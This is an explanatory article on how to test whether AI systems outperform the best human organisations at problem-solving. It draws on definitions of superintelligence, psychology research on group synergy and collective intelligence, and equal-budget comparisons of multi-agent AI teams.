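# Measuring whether AI systems outperform the best human organisations at problem-solving

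## What the question asks and where it comes from

Researchers and companies that track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually measure it against people. Most use a single person as the benchmark, such as an average adult, a specialist or a champion. Some instead use an organisation, meaning a lasting group of people with divided roles, shared procedures, tools and the authority to act, such as a laboratory, an agency or a firm. The claim to test is then that an AI system solves problems better than the best human organisation. An AI system here means one or more AI models together with the software, tools and instructions they run with.

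As it stands, that claim is too vague to check. A company that leads the world in chip design may be hopeless at running a clinical trial, so "the best organisation" has no meaning until someone names the problems. Someone also has to name the opponent, which could be one existing company or the strongest team that anyone could assemble from the whole industry. The opponent's tools matter too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the number of engineers needed to produce a new chip at about 400 in the late 1990s (Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*), and 400 engineers with simulation software are a far stronger opponent than 400 without it. Finally, both sides need a set budget of time, money, computation, information and attempts, because an AI system that beats the engineers over an afternoon could still lose to them over two years.

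A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A baseline is a score that testers compare new results with, and a human baseline comes from people who attempted the same problems. An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running a program or searching the web, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until the job is finished. A team of agents, often copies of one model, splits a job and exchanges messages. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Computing costs rise with the number of tokens, so testers often count tokens for an AI system where they would count working hours for people.

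*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) specifies most of the details the question leaves open in its description of artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times faster. The technology is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and in the extreme case they could match any AI by building a superintelligent one and giving it the problem. But such a group is hypothetical, so no one can test its performance, and assuming that it is well coordinated removes much of what slows real organisations down.

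*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes something closer to a test, in which groups of experts face the same tasks as the AI agent, on the same infrastructure and under the same price caps. For each family of tasks, the evaluator subtracts the experts' average quality from the agent's and divides by the standard error of the difference. A result of 2 or more counts as a win for the agent. The winning lead may still be small, because the standard error shrinks as tasks are added and even a tiny advantage will eventually clear the threshold. The groups of experts also lack an organisation's procedures and authority to act.

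### The bars that definitions use

The lowest standard in common use is the typical adult. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They say this does not mean "a superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills, and that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". They divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, and adapt tests that psychologists use on individual people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%.

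Another approach ranks AI among people by percentile. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of this kind in 2023, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans, as the chess program Stockfish does within chess. The scale ranks individuals and not organisations, so even its top level only requires a system to outperform each person separately.

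Some writers compare AI with the most capable individuals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes full AGI as doing all the cognitive work that even the most capable humans do, and asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know combined into one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive could, as Angelo (2026) reported. Altman's example involves running an organisation, but it still compares AI with one person. Outperforming a chief executive is different from outperforming the whole company, which has thousands of other people in it.

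*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI has also mentioned a much higher bar than any of these, an AI more intelligent than all humans put together. "Better than all humans" can therefore mean better than any individual human or better than all humans combined, and outperforming the best organisation falls somewhere between the two.

### Bostrom's definitions

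In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could run on any hardware, even a network of computers. The definition excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom granted that they perform tasks no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

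Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept that breadth. In the wording that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, a superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The book also separates three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, in the summary given by EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*.
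- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*).
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*).

These forms are defined against different baselines. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including any organisation that counts as one. A speed superintelligence is compared with one typical mind. A very fast ordinary mind might finish a year's paperwork in an hour and still lack the range of skills found among a hospital's staff.

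AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, applies the three forms to corporations. Corporations come closest to the collective form, because a large staff can divide up the design of a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops. Yet no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and according to the site, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity as Einstein did. The physicist example is a thought experiment, but it points to a real limit on the organisational bar. Organisations have an advantage on work that people can split into parallel pieces, but may not have one on work that depends on a single exceptional train of thought.

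### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for tracking its progress. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* gave the details:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days taking actions for a user |
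| 4 | Innovators | Come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

OpenAI's executives placed the company at level 1 and close to level 2, and called the scale a work in progress. Goldman noticed that the scale didn't mention AGI, the company's stated goal. Axios, in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, doubted that a phrase like "human-level problem solving" was any easier to define than AGI. Level 2 specifies an opponent (someone with a doctorate) and a rule about tools (none), but level 5 specifies neither.

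Within days the researcher David Manheim objected to the "human-level" label on OpenAI's scale (Davidmanheim (2024), in *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's "Human Level" Superintelligence Hierarchy*). Manheim argued that an AI that replaces whole organisations looks like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, although OpenAI might have meant systems only as capable as human organisations. Manheim also questioned the order of the levels, since plenty of organisations run grocery stores or taxi fleets without employing anyone with a doctorate.

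The two objections are in tension. If running a taxi firm is enough for level 5, that level is far below Bostrom's collective form, which must vastly outstrip everything that exists. If level 5 means doing the work of the best research laboratory, Manheim's worry about the label has much more force. Either way, the AI would do work beyond any one person, but how far beyond depends on the organisation, and OpenAI did not name one.

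### Why passing every individual is not enough

Forecasters can reach different answers depending on whether they compare AI with individuals or with organisations. Organisations already do things that none of their members can do alone, so AI could outperform each person before it outperforms the organisations those people form.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate the gap with a small economic model. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. The product needs both skills, so competence is scored by the harmonic mean, an average that a low value pulls down sharply. A coder alone scores 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team of one coder and one writer has an average skill of 5 in both tasks, which gives a competence of 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at each task would score 3, which is higher than any of these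 people working alone but lower than the team.

What if the AI were better than every person at every task? Here the answer turns on how many copies may compete. In the model, output per worker depends on competence *L*, the number of workers *m* and their average ability to coordinate *k*:

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*k* − 1)

The exponential term stands for the gains from dividing up work, which level off as the group grows. The last term stands for the losses from coordination, which keep growing as long as *k* is below 1. Coders and writers have a *k* of 0.75, and a balanced team of six produces about 83 units. By the same formula, one copy of an AI with a skill of 10 at both tasks and the same *k* produces about 20 units, and six copies produce about 165. The AI therefore falls far short of the team or easily beats it depending on how many copies the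 rules allow, with no change in its skill.

The numbers are assumed, and using the harmonic mean also assumes that the skills complement each other. On a pure coding job, the writers would add little. But the model isolates how well people's skills fit together and how much work a group can take on, both of which a bar based on individual performance leaves out.

Many forecasts assume that AI will also compete as a group. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pictures superintelligence as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes as countless models that work for weeks without supervision and cooperate with one another. But agents do not always cooperate well. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because of misunderstandings, context lost in handovers and faulty checking. They also cite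 a finding that extra agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps must be done in order. One agent's score is therefore weak evidence of how well a thousand agents would perform together.

### Organisations as an example of superhuman intelligence

The idea of learning about advanced AI from human groups is older than the current scales. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, set out the idea, proposed a research agenda and listed several ways in which a group might outthink a person. Through aggregation, a large accounting firm can complete more audits than a single accountant, though rarely in proportion to its staff. Specialisation allows people with different skills to make things, even a pencil, that none of them could make alone. Teaching helps too, because learning a method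 from a colleague usually takes less effort than working it out. Groups can also correct errors, because members spot each other's bad suggestions and random mistakes tend to cancel out when they average their estimates.

Aggregation alone only increases how much work a group can do. AI Impacts gives the example of ten therapists, who see ten times as many patients as one but don't treat any of them better. Specialisation and error correction can let a group solve harder problems, which is the advantage that matters when comparing problem-solving. AI Impacts also gathered seven experiments, most of which favoured groups, but two of them involved groups of no more than four people. It left open whether large organisations do much better than a single human on any measure.

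Others have since put the idea more boldly. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and should be seen as a collective system, not a machine (Harvard Gazette (2025)). Altman made a similar suggestion about society as a whole in an interview a week after GPT-5's launch (Cassel, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Sees a Future Beyond GPT-5 With Collective 'Superintelligence'*). Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes these cases. The dispute is largely about what "superintelligence" means, and a forecaster who settled it would still not know which problems a given organisation can solve.

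A reader's comment on the AI Impacts page came closer to a usable bar. The reader wanted AI compared with large groups as well as small ones, and named a large scientific institute, a national state and all human science of the last hundred years. The reader thought an AI would need to at least match the institute to improve itself, and to outpace science perhaps 10 to 100 times to really influence human life. Another commenter doubted that corporations were worth comparing with AI, given how long they persist in obvious mistakes. The first reader's three examples differ in kind as well as in size. An institute has a director, a budget and a list of projects, so a tester could in principle give it a problem and a deadline. A state has authority over far more than problem-solving. No one is in charge of science as a whole, and its record comes from thousands of organisations that compete,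 copy and correct one another over decades.

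## When a group does better than its members

A research institute might solve a problem because its scientists work well together, or because it employs so many of them that one was likely to find the answer alone. To judge the institute as a unit, a tester has to tell these explanations apart. Psychologists have tried to do this since at least the 1930s, mostly with small groups of students. They compare each group with a nominal group of the same number of people, who work separately and whose results the researchers combine afterwards.

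### Four yardsticks

Researchers measure a group's gain against four yardsticks, roughly from lowest to highest:

- The average member. A group that does better than its average member would alone shows weak synergy.
- The best member. A group that does better than its best member would alone shows strong synergy.
- A majority vote among members who have answered separately.
- The truth-wins baseline, which is the score a group would get if it succeeded whenever at least one member, working alone, would have succeeded.

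Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, gave a formula for the truth-wins baseline. If each person solves a problem alone with probability *p*, then all *n* members fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so:

probability that at least one member succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five people each have an independent 0.3 chance of finding the right answer, all five fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the baseline chance that at least one succeeds is 0.83. If the same five people vote on a question with two possible answers, the right answer wins only if three, four or five of them choose it. Those probabilities (0.132, 0.028 and 0.002) add up to 0.16, so the group will probably vote for the wrong answer even though at least one member probably has the right one.

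The vote here does worse than a single member, so it doesn't always belong third in the list. Voting lowers accuracy when most people are wrong and raises it when most are right. With *p* at 0.7, a vote of five is right 84% of the time. The truth-wins baseline is never lower than the other three.

The formula assumes that people fail independently. Colleagues who trained together may share blind spots, which makes it less likely that at least one of them will succeed. The formula also works only for one question at a time. Suppose each person has a 0.6 chance of success on half the questions in a test and no chance on the rest. Their average is 0.3, but at least one of five people will be right on only 49% of the questions, not the 83% that the formula gives for 0.3, because extra people don't help on the impossible half.

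### Shaw's puzzles

Lorge and Solomon used the formula to re-examine a 1932 experiment by the psychologist Marjorie Shaw, which social scientists often cited as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. Shaw split a social psychology class into five groups of four and 21 students who worked alone. Everyone attempted the same three puzzles in the same order. Two were river crossings, one with jealous husbands and their wives and one with missionaries and cannibals. The last was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

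| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Truth-wins baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The groups look far better than individuals, but most of that advantage disappears on the first and last puzzles when they are compared with the truth-wins baseline, and chance could easily explain the rest. Only the missionaries result contradicted the formula, and the baseline of zero there rests on 21 failures, which don't prove that nobody could have solved the puzzle. With only five groups, one more success or failure would move a group result by 20 percentage points, so the comparison could also have missed a real benefit from discussion.

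Shaw credited discussion for the groups' success, and some of the results support this. According to AI Impacts' summary, on two later problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. On the jealous husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and none of the groups did.

Lorge and Solomon offered another explanation for the first-move result. The puzzle may have two stages, which different members of a group can solve. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, a random group of four succeeds 61% of the time, almost exactly what Shaw observed. Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages to fit the data, so the match isn't evidence for their model. But the model shows how a group can beat the truth-wins baseline by pooling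 abilities, even when no member could solve the whole puzzle alone.

### Process loss and types of task

Groups also achieve less than their members jointly could, a shortfall that the psychologist Ivan Steiner called process loss in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). It happens when people wait for each other, argue, put in less effort because others share the work, or go along with a bad plan to keep the peace.

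Measuring the loss requires an estimate of what the members could have achieved, and this depends on how the task combines their work. Steiner's typology covers the main cases:

| Type of task | What determines the group's result | Example | Fair yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of everyone's work | Checking a pile of invoices | The total that the members would produce separately |
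| Disjunctive | One member's answer, if the group adopts it | Solving a puzzle | The truth-wins baseline |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member's performance | Climbing a mountain on one rope | The weakest member |
| Compensatory | The average of members' judgements | Estimating a weight | The average of separate estimates |

*Matching or Crashing?* (2015) applies the typology to online crowds and also lists discretionary tasks, where the group decides how to combine contributions.

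Comparing a group with the wrong baseline can make it look much better or worse than it is. Five invoice checkers will get through more invoices than the best of them could alone, even if they never speak, so beating the best member is no achievement. On a conjunctive task, where every member must succeed, beating the best member is close to impossible. If five people each succeed independently 90% of the time and one success is enough, the group should almost never fail, so a 70% success rate would mean a large process loss. If all five must succeed, the expected rate is 0.9^5, or 59%, so 70% would be impressive.

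Much of what organisations do mixes these types. Designing a chip requires finding a good overall layout, where one engineer's idea may be enough, and then designing hundreds of components that must all work. A manager can also give the hardest component to the strongest engineer, so the staff could achieve more than if the work were divided at random. No single measure therefore fits a whole project, and a tester would have to break it into parts first.

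### Whether members can recognise the right answer

The truth-wins baseline assumes that a group will adopt a correct answer once somebody proposes it. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when this happens, and placed problems on a scale from intellective to judgemental. An intellective problem, such as one in algebra, has an answer that people can demonstrate to be correct, while a judgemental problem, such as which of two advertisements is more appealing, does not.

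In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what makes an answer demonstrable. Group members need to share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to find a solution within it. Those who can't solve the problem must still be able to recognise a correct solution, and whoever does solve it needs the ability, time and motivation to show the others.

*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people recognise a correct solution when they see one. The researchers gave each of 296 people online one of two kinds of puzzle. One was to find a route that visits every point on a map once, which anyone can check by tracing it. The other was to pick a winning move in a strategy game, where checking a move means working through the opponent's possible replies. Fewer than one person in five solved the hard version of either puzzle. The researchers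 then showed people a correct and an incorrect solution. Among those who had failed the hard route puzzle, 88% accepted the correct solution and 94% rejected the incorrect one. Among those who had failed the hard game puzzle, the figures were 36% and 45%.

Amir and colleagues used these rates to simulate groups that decide by majority. On the route puzzle, larger groups did better and approached the truth-wins baseline. On the game, performance peaked at 12 members and then fell, even though larger groups were more likely to include someone with the right move. Beyond 12, each new member was more likely to help vote down a correct answer than to supply one. The participants never talked to each other, so the simulation leaves out the chance that a solver would persuade the rest. Large organisations still risk rejecting correct answers in this way, because the people who approve a design are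 often not the people who could have produced it.

Small groups can beat their best member on problems where a correct answer is easy to demonstrate. Laughlin's team showed this in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). In these problems, ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn the players propose a sum in letters, receive the answer in letters, guess at the code and learn whether the guess is right. If A + A comes back as A, then A must be 0. Adding all ten letters together identifies two letters at once, those for 4 and 5, because the ten digits add up to 45.

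Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals* described an experiment with 760 students. Groups of three, four and five showed strong synergy: they used more complex sums and needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of two needed more turns than the larger groups, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals on arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits.

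Laughlin's earlier work on rule-finding gave a weaker result. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, published in 1991, groups of four had to infer a hidden rule from examples. In the first experiment, they found correct rules about as often as the second-best of four individuals, though they were as good as the best at rejecting rules that the evidence had ruled out. In the second experiment, with more time and evidence, groups still only matched the best individual at both. A rule that fits all the examples so far may still be wrong, so it is harder to prove to the others than a letter code that the experimenter confirms on every turn. The difference between the two experiments also shows that how a group compares with individuals can depend on how long the test lasts.

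### The best member overall or on each question

The most lopsided result in favour of groups comes from real courses. In a 1989 study by Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black, students took a test alone and then immediately retook it as a team. The questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and both scores counted towards the course grade, so the students had a reason to try. Of the 222 teams, 215 scored higher than their best member had alone.

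Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that total scores don't show what happened on each question. Suppose one student gets the first seven questions right on a ten-question test, and a teammate gets the last seven right. If the pair scores 8 together, it has shown strong synergy, because its best member scored only 7. But between them the two students knew all ten answers, so the truth-wins baseline is 10, and the pair lost two correct answers by working together.

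Tindale and Larson applied this test question by question to data like Michaelsen's, and the teams never reached the truth-wins baseline. The teams had beaten their best members because different members knew the answers to different questions. There was no sign that they worked out answers none of them had known.

A hospital would outscore any of its doctors on a broad exam even if it used only half of what its staff know, and that breadth is valuable to patients. But knowledge of dermatology helps little with a single hard problem in cardiology. A high score on a broad exam is therefore weak evidence that an organisation could solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone.

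### How complexity changes the result

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied the difficulty of one task while keeping everything else the same. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and participants tried to maximise the total value while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbors". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

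The researchers first measured the skill of 1,200 people by having each solve five problems alone. Of these, 828 took part in a second phase, 591 in groups of three and 237 alone. They solved five more problems of varying complexity, with ten minutes for each. Group members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. For comparison, the researchers drew sets of three people from the 237 who worked alone. From each set they picked either a random person or the one with the best first-phase score, speed or efficiency (score divided by time).

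The groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual but slightly lower than the highest-scoring one. Their speed depended on the problem's complexity. On the most complex problem, they finished as quickly as the fastest individual and were more efficient than the most efficient one. On simple problems, they were much less efficient than the best individuals.

The researchers had recorded the time of every move, so they could see where groups gained and lost time. Groups lost time by exploring further after they had found their best solution, and then by agreeing to submit. These delays were about the same length on easy and hard problems. Groups gained time by finding the best solution sooner, but only on complex problems, where the gain outweighed the delays. Groups also showed a direct form of process loss, failing to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time,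 compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

Two details of the design favour the groups. First, the "best" individual is the person who did best earlier, which is how a manager would have to choose, rather than whoever did best on the problem itself. The truth-wins approach would set a higher bar. Second, the efficiency measure uses elapsed time, although three people who take as long as one person use three times as many working hours. The group is therefore the better choice for a manager who needs a plan quickly, but not for one who pays by the hour.

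*The Task Space* describes a much wider experiment, in which 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. Groups beat a random individual in 93% of the conditions, but the best individual in only 26%. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Greater complexity again helped groups on the room problem but hurt them on Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions. Groups beat the best individual at constructing words but not at writing advertisements, although a standard classification treats both as idea-generation tasks.

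Weak synergy is common in small groups, but strong synergy appears only on some tasks, so it is risky to extrapolate from any one experiment, including the letters-to-numbers studies. All the groups in these experiments were also temporary teams of strangers or students, with no established procedures and little time to learn to work together.

### Kasparov against the World

A large group can still lose to one expert. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against the World team, which anyone could join. The team discussed possible moves online and chose each one by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

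Chess moves are hard for weaker players to check, so a vote can easily reject the best suggestion, as in the simulation by Amir and colleagues. Moves must also be chosen in order, so until the team has settled move 39, extra players can only analyse possibilities for move 40.

The World could have had synergy and still lost, because synergy means playing better than any of its own members, and Kasparov wasn't one of them. The game tested how strong the team was against an outside opponent, and a claim that AI outperforms organisations is also about that kind of strength. An organisation with heavy process loss may still be the strongest opponent available.

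### The same problem in AI testing

A team of AI agents can also appear to benefit from cooperation when it has only made more attempts. Agents that debate a question may use ten times as many tokens as a single agent, and the same tokens could have paid for ten separate answers. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, a paper from November 2026, propose a test that removes this advantage, which they call the equal-budget ladder. It works as follows:

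1. Count the tokens that the team writes on a task and divide by the average number that one agent writes when working alone. The result, *n*, is how many independent agents the same tokens would buy.
2. Run independent copies of the same model on the same tasks, giving each copy only the information that one team member had.
3. Compare the team's accuracy with that of one agent (level 1), then with a majority vote of *n* agents (level 2), and finally with pass@*n* (level 3), which is the AI tester's name for the truth-wins baseline. The team has to pass each level in turn, by more than chance would explain.

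No method of choosing among independent answers can reach Level 3. If *n* agents each give an answer and a rule picks one, the pick can be right only if at least one of the answers is right. The rule's accuracy therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one answer is right, which is pass@*n*. This limit applies to a vote, to a choice based on the agents' confidence, and even to a perfect judge who reads all their reasoning. A team that scores above pass@*n* must have produced correct answers that its members would not have reached separately.

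Pass@*n* is a realistic target for some problems and not others, as is the truth-wins baseline for people. When software can check a mathematical proof, a system can submit many attempts and keep any that pass. For such problems, He and colleagues treat a vote and pass@*n* as the same thing. Without a checker, a correct answer somewhere among ten is of little use to someone who can't tell which it is.

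When every agent saw the same information, teamwork added little. He and colleagues tested three existing methods of cooperation on six benchmarks, using a small model, and none beat a majority vote that used the same amount of compute. With a larger model, they tested teams of four on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Agents that shared a message board answered 91% correctly and agents that debated answered 90%, while pass@*n* was 95%. Neither team did measurably better than one agent. Because the agents had the same evidence, most messages contained nothing new, and sometimes confident agents outvoted the only one that was right.

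The results changed when the researchers split the facts among the agents. They used hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced for human groups in 1985. In such a task, a committee might have to choose among three job candidates. Everyone has read the facts that make one candidate look best, but each member also knows something the others don't, and together these private facts show that a different candidate is better. Human groups often get such decisions wrong because they spend their time discussing what everybody already knows.

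Four agents worked on 65 decisions of this kind:

| How the agents cooperated | Accuracy | Cost in single agents (*n*) | pass@*n* | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted messages on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% | 2 |
| Debated for two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% | 2 |
| Debated for three rounds, knowing that the facts were split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% | 3 |
| Passed on their private facts word for word | 96% | 6.2 | 65% | 3 |

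The teams whose agents simply forwarded facts were the most accurate and cost the least to run. In the other teams, agents often shared conclusions drawn from partial information, and their teammates adopted those conclusions without seeing the missing facts. Even so, most teams reached level 2 easily, because agents working alone usually chose the misleading candidate, which therefore also won their vote.

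When He and colleagues gave one agent all the facts and an equal budget, it was right 94% of the time, barely less than the best team's 96%. The team's large lead over pass@*n* thus came almost entirely from combining information that the experimenters had divided. Real organisations depend on this skill, since no employee knows everything that the others know. But the result gives little reason to think that the team reasons better than one well-informed agent.

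Dividing up the reading helped for a similar reason. In another test, each answer depended on several documents, and no agent was allowed enough steps to open them all. A team that divided the documents among readers and had one agent combine their findings answered 93% of the questions, against a pass@*n* of about 17%. The researchers had kept only questions that a single agent with the same step limit mostly failed, which partly explains the size of the gap. A single agent allowed more steps might have been able to answer the questions without a team.

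The ladder also measures process loss in tokens. In one version of the hidden-profile test, each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to a teammate. Some teams organised themselves around one agent that collected every fact, which raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. But these teams used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, and in a closely related test, self-organising teams spent roughly two thirds of their tokens on coordination. When the researchers appointed the central agent in advance, accuracy rose to 86% with about half as many tokens. The ladder probably understates the computation used for communication, because it counts the tokens that agents write but not those they read.

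## Whether groups have a general problem-solving ability

A group can beat its best member at one task and do much worse than that member at another. Some groups might still be better than others at almost everything. If so, a tester could give a laboratory a few short tasks, use the results to predict how well it would handle new problems, and then give AI systems the same tasks.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*, and an hour of testing helps predict school grades and success at work. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups, which they called the collective intelligence factor, or *c*.

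### How researchers extract a factor

The method relies on correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tasks means that the groups' scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that groups good at one task tend to be bad at the other. Researchers then proceed as follows:

1. Give many groups the same varied set of tasks.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tasks.
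3. Find the single quantity, or factor, that best accounts for all the correlations. Each task gets a loading, which is its correlation with the factor.
4. Give each group a factor score by adding up its task results, with more weight on the tasks that have high loadings.

The table shows the correlations Woolley and colleagues found among five tasks in their first study. The loadings come from *g versus c*, a later review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021).

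| Task | Brainstorming | Visual puzzles | Moral judgement | Shopping plan | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | | | | | 0.32 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.30 | | | | 0.73 |
| Moral judgement | 0.12 | 0.27 | | | 0.36 |
| Shopping plan | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | | 0.57 |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

If the tasks share only one factor, the correlation between any two tasks should equal the product of their loadings. For visual puzzles and typing, the product is 0.73 × 0.69 = 0.50, which matches the correlation in the table. The largest mismatch is for brainstorming and typing, where the product is 0.22 and the actual correlation is 0.13. A single factor therefore describes these five tasks quite well.

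Researchers usually report how much of the variation in scores the factor explains. When all *k* tasks have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor's share of the total variation is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The average correlation in the table is 0.28, so the formula gives a share of 42%, close to the 43% that Woolley and colleagues reported. But five unrelated tasks would still give 20%, because the formula assigns one task's worth of variation to the factor even when the tasks share nothing. A stricter calculation, which averages the squared loadings, gives 31%, so most of the difference between groups on a typical task is unrelated to *c*.

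### What the 2010 studies found

In the first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks, and at the end each group played checkers against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, compared with only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the highest intelligence in the group. With 40 groups, chance could easily explain the two lower correlations.

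The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and a broader set of tasks, and the first factor explained 44% of the variation. The final task was to design and build a model house, garage and pool with limited materials and strict building rules. The advantage of *c* was smaller here, as its correlation with the groups' results was 0.28, against 0.18 for average intelligence. Among 63 people who did the same task alone, the correlation between intelligence and results was 0.33, so intelligence seems to have helped individuals more than groups.

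Woolley and colleagues also looked for what might produce a high *c*:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Highest intelligence in the group | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

The researchers measured social sensitivity with a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Women scored higher on it, which explained most of the link between *c* and the proportion of women. The figure for speaking turns is the largest, but it comes from only the groups whose members wore electronic badges that recorded who was talking. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

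The eyes test may be a poor instrument for this purpose. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), many people score close to its maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

None of this is evidence of synergy, because *c* measures a group's performance relative to other groups, not to its own members. A group could have the highest *c* in a study and still do worse on every task than its best member would alone.

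### How well *c* predicts new tasks

The largest study of *c*, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pools 22 datasets with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The team, which included Woolley, again found strong support for a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor explained 44% of the variation, almost the same as in 2010. However, all the data came from the team's own studies, and only about half of those had been published.

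Riedl and colleagues also ranked the predictors of *c*. The way a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). The way a group works together includes how much effort members put in, how they divide the work, and whether the right person does each part. The researchers measured these while groups were doing the tasks, which makes a close link with *c* likely. In a typing task, for example, a group that puts in more effort types more text, and most of its score depends on the amount of text.

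A better test of *c* is whether it predicts results on tasks outside the original set. Rowe and colleagues combined nine such comparisons, covering 857 groups, and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means *c* explains about 7% of the variation in results (0.26 squared). The individual correlations ranged from −0.15, for learning in video-game teams, to 0.58, for learning in a coordination game. The correlation was 0.11 for a presentation that student groups gave as long as a semester later.

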